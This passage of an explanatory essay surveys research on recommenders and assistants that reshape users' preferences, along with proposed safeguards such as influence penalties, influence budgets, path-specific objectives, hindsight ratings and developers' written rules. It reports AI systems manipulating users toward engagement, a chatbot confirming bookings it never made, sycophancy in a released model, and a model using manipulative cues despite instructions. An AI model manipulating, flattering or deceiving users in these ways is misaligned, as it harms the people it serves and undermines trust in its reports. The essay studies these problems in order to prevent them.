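The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users to one spot on the circle, where they enjoyed items they would originally have found worthless. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to the safe shifts, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

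The penalised recommender's higher total is expected, since training maximised that total. The method also worked in a harder test, in which the recommender trained on the learned model of users, as it would have to in practice. The total was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, and the penalty reduced engagement by only 14%.

The learned model was less reliable for measuring how bad a recommender was. It estimated a total of 8.91 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, whose true total was 6.33, and slightly underestimated the penalised one, though it ranked the two correctly. A company that approved any feed with an estimated total above some threshold could still let through a manipulative one, because the model's largest errors were overestimates for the recommenders that changed people most.

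The researchers deliberately designed their simulation to reward manipulation, and real feeds may not do that. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulated users didn't have. The researchers define "preferences" as whatever explains a user's next choice, so the method could miss a change in values that hasn't yet affected what someone clicks.

The penalty can also discourage good changes. A recommender that helped Daniel come to love jazz would probably lose points, because his earlier self found it boring. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They call their list of safe shifts incomplete and combine several scores because they don't fully trust any one of them.

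### A budget for influence

Instead of trading influence off against engagement, developers could set a hard limit on it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes such a limit. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at step *t* between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system and under a baseline policy. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad \sum_t \Delta_t\le B$$

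The first caps the distance at each step, and the second caps the total.

Suppose we measure a user's interest in true crime from 0 to 100 each week, with a weekly cap of 5 and a total budget of 15. The table uses invented figures to compare a new feed with two possible baselines.

| Week | New feed | Chronological feed | Gap | Previous version of the feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
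| 1 | 23 | 21 | 2 | 22 | 1 |
| 2 | 26 | 22 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 23 | 6 | 28 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 31 | 1 |
| Total | | | 20 | | 4 |

Whoever picks the baseline largely decides whether the system passes. The new feed passes easily when compared with the previous version, but against a chronological feed it exceeds the weekly cap in week 3 and the total budget in week 4.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits open. It suggests that a human tutor might serve as the baseline for an educational system, and that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone is already heading for harm. For example, if a man would drink more every month without help, an assistant that helped him stop would use up its budget for departing from that baseline.

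A company has an interest in setting a lenient baseline. Users could set their own instead. Someone learning Spanish, for example, might allow a large change in their taste for Spanish films but only a small one in their politics. But a user whom the feed has already changed may allow much more change of the same kind. A regulator could keep one baseline in place for years, but the company would have to keep a random group of users on the baseline feed, because otherwise nobody would know how people develop when they use it.

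The weekly cap limits the size of the gap, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. In week 3 the user's interest rises by 3 points, as it does every week, but the gap exceeds the cap. The formula also counts a lasting change again every week. If the gap settled at 4, it would use up 4 points of the budget each week until the system had to push the person back. Pushing them back might be appropriate for a harmful habit, but not for a language they had learned.

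The formula can also miss influence because it compares the preferences a person would have on average under each policy. If a feed were equally likely to move someone 20 points left or 20 points right, the average wouldn't change and the measured influence would be zero.

The baseline's age matters too, as the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests. The assistants in that model, which pull users towards a record *M* of their values *V*, update the record by

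$$M_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)M_t+\lambda V_t$$

If λ is small, the record becomes outdated and the assistant pulls its user towards values that no longer suit their circumstances. Users in the model trust an assistant whose record matches their own values, whether or not those values still fit the world, so the record and the user's values can both become outdated while trust stays high. A budget measured against such a record would penalise people for growing. But if λ were 0.5, each step would erase half of any gap between the record and the user's current values, including gaps the system had caused.

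*Constructive Alignment* adds other limits. For example, the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences, and the person must not strongly regret the outcome. Converted Bob would have no regrets, but the limit on factual errors would count against filling his head with conspiracy theories. The limits may therefore work better together than separately. So far they are only a mathematical sketch, with no experiments, and they all require measuring states of mind that nobody can observe directly.

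### Giving no credit for changing people

A system with an influence budget still gains by changing people, up to the limit. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to remove this gain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers would struggle to specify which beliefs a news feed should encourage, and most people wouldn't want them to try.

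An action can raise a recommender's reward in two ways. It can suit the person as they are, or it can change the person so that later actions earn more. A path-specific objective counts only the first. Let $Z_a$ be the preferences the person would have after action *a*, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the ones they would have after some default action. Ordinary training maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, the reward from the action given its effects on the person. The path-specific objective is, apart from a constant,

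$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

so the action gets the reward it would have earned if the person had developed as they would under the default.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still blocking the short way. That route then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

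The agent can still adapt when circumstances change. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent calculates from the new situation and takes the short path, which a simple ban on that path would not allow.

The same calculation protects Bob. If training holds his preferences fixed at their current state, showing him three conspiracy theories earns −300 instead of 100, while doing nothing still earns 30. But if a friend later converts Bob into a believer, the calculation starts from his new preferences, and the system shows him conspiracy theories. The system isn't rewarded for keeping him a believer, though it may still do so.

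The designers still have to choose a default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the person would have changed under a trusted policy. If that is impossible, designers could use a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume they stay the same.

Working out the reward is also difficult. Developers need to know how a user would have reacted to a feed if it hadn't changed them, but they can only observe how the changed user reacts. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine that hypothetical reaction. Developers also need a simulation or further assumptions about how people work.

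They tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating users' interests, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in users' interests. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving recommenders between copies of the simulation, the fix that Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate.

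People's interests still drifted even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often. The path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalises the resulting change. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content a person finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. A system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show it because it is interesting.

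The method is therefore safe only for parts of the world that are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. Several of the experiments on real feeds barely changed attitudes, which gives this some support. Attachment to a companion chatbot is probably less stable. Developers could combine a path-specific objective, which removes the reason to change people, with a penalty that limits the changes that happen anyway.

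### Ratings that take account of consequences

These methods do not change the ratings, but some manipulation succeeds only because people rate an answer before they discover its consequences, as with the chatbot that confirmed bookings it hadn't made. *RLHS* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulation of what happens next before they rate the answer.

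Suppose a student asks a shop's chatbot whether a laptop will run her editing software, and the chatbot lacks the information to answer. There is a 40% chance that the software won't run. In this invented example, she immediately rates a confident "yes" 9 out of 10 and an honest "I'm not sure, check with the maker" only 6. In hindsight, she would rate the confident answer 9 if the software ran and 1 if it didn't, which averages 5.8. She would still rate the honest answer 6, or more if it had saved her from a bad purchase, so it would now score higher than the confident one.

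*RLHS* reports simulations of three tasks in which a chatbot acts as a consultant, along with experiments on people. Hindsight training left users significantly better off than standard RLHF with immediate feedback, while keeping them highly satisfied. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the chatbot hadn't been trained on. These results are encouraging because they suggest that developers don't always have to choose between satisfying users and helping them.

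However, a laptop either runs the software or doesn't, and the student's idea of a good laptop stays the same. Hindsight is much less useful when the answer has changed how the person judges it. Alice would still rate her assistant highly after a year of soothing conversations, because those conversations would have changed her idea of a good assistant.

The advantage of simulated hindsight over waiting a year is that evaluators read about the future without living through it, so they can judge it by the values they hold today. Their judgment then depends heavily on what the description includes. An evaluator who reads only that Alice is happy will approve, but may not if the description adds that she has stopped seeing her doctor and used to worry about her heart. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss what happens in long, multi-stage processes, and the slow formation of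 a habit is one of those.

### People who are still finding out what they like

People's choices can also change without any influence from the system, because people are still learning what they enjoy. A new subscriber to a film service might try documentaries, comedies and horror before settling on thrillers. A recommender that treats every choice as equally well informed will misread the early ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone.

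The first assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner. Regret here means the total enjoyment lost by not picking the best option every time. A no-regret learner can make mistakes forever, but their average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

For such a person, a very simple rule works well: predict that their favourite is whatever they chose last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1 and the person's total regret over *T* choices is at most $f(T)$, then someone who acted on these predictions would lose at most

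$$1+f(T)$$

In the proof, each prediction copies the person's previous choice, so it loses exactly what that choice lost, and the first guess loses at most 1. If the person loses 100 points over 10,000 films, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per film.

But the observer may learn nothing else. Someone who watches only thrillers might love them and hate everything else, or might like all films equally and never bother to switch. Either way, the person has zero regret and makes the same choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much this kind of learner likes each option. That is a problem for an assistant that has to suggest a second choice when the thriller has sold out.

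Occasional lapses help an observer infer what a learner values. The second kind of learner chooses by the exponential formula, picking the options it currently estimates to be better more often, but not always. Its estimates approach the truth over time, and an observer can then convert the frequency of each choice into a score. If someone picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and the formula's reliability parameter is 1, the score gap between thrillers and comedies is ln(60/30), or about 0.69, and the gap between comedies and documentaries is ln(30/10), or about 1.10.

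The early experiments distort these frequencies but make up a smaller share of the record as it grows. The main guarantee for this learner is that the observer's total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero. If the learner's own total error grows with the square root of *T*, the observer's grows only slightly faster. The bound is weaker if the person rarely picks some of the options, and it applies only after they have tried each one.

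These results assume that a person has one fixed set of true preferences and gradually discovers it. If a recommender narrowed a woman's taste to true crime, her choices would settle down just as they would if she had discovered a lifelong love of it, and the observer would record this as her true preference. The observer in the theory also only watches, whereas a recommender decides what she gets to try. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting as well.

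The method can therefore help a system avoid misreading people, but it does not stop the system from changing them. It is also theoretical and has not been tested on people, who may not learn in either of these ways. It could still help with Daniel, because a system that expected him to be learning would be slower to conclude from one dull concert that he dislikes jazz.

### Standards for a good assistant

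Tan and colleagues argue for a larger change, in which developers would stop treating a person's preferences as the target and instead train each system to meet the standards of its social role. A good tutor, for example, tries to change what a student understands and perhaps what she enjoys, but it would be inappropriate for a receptionist to try to do either.

In their account, a general assistant shouldn't assume it knows what someone values, or that what that person wanted in one situation carries over to another. When the options are hard to compare, such as taking a job abroad or staying near an ailing parent, it should help the person understand the choice without favouring an answer. It should recognise that someone's values can take priority over their immediate request. It should also let those values develop through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting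 them.

Training AI systems to meet a standard of good assistance, rather than to satisfy users' preferences, may not be far from current practice. Tan and colleagues point out that paid raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than report what they personally want, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters him into blaming his sister. The answer has succeeded if the goal is to please him, but if the goal is good assistance, his rating may be mistaken, and developers have a reason to look for other evidence.

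Raters can still apply a standard badly, and a chatbot that learns to look helpful will fool some of them. The standard can also be too vague. "Respect her values" doesn't settle whether an assistant should order the burger Alice asks for. The assistant's role can narrow the question. Refusing is part of the service if Alice signed up for a dieting coach, but not if she is using a food delivery app.

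Someone also has to set the standards. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them, and they warn against simply counting votes. If most raters don't notice a kind of insult, a system trained on the majority's judgement will keep producing it. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm, partly because those people often know more about it. For companion apps, that might mean listening to lonely users and to people who have struggled to stop using them.

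Such negotiations would be slow, and people who disagree about religion or politics will also disagree about what an assistant should say on those subjects. They may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave when it doesn't know which side its user is on than to agree on what everyone should value.

### Developers' written rules

For now, developers write most of the rules themselves. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against their customers' basic interests.

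The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping them find other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a similar rule to its Model Spec against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

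The disclosure test would catch much of the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues worry about, but it can miss open pressure, such as a companion app pleading with its user. The reflection test again raises the question of which self should do the reflecting. Both tests are still more specific than a thumbs-up, and developers can use them in training when a user's approval conflicts with them.

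A written rule does nothing unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the GPT-4o update without first testing it for sycophancy. Prompt instructions aren't always enough either. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative cues even when told not to deceive anyone.

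Published evidence does not yet show whether Anthropic's new constitution made a difference. The large study of Claude's conversations used data from the month before the constitution appeared. Anthropic could repeat the study on a newer model with the same classifiers and publish the comparison, although its users and their requests will have changed.

Outsiders can check some rules without a company's help. Anyone could run De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test on a general assistant whose developer promises not to encourage dependence. Rules about reliance are harder to check, because a tester would have to follow people for months to find out whether they still call their friends.
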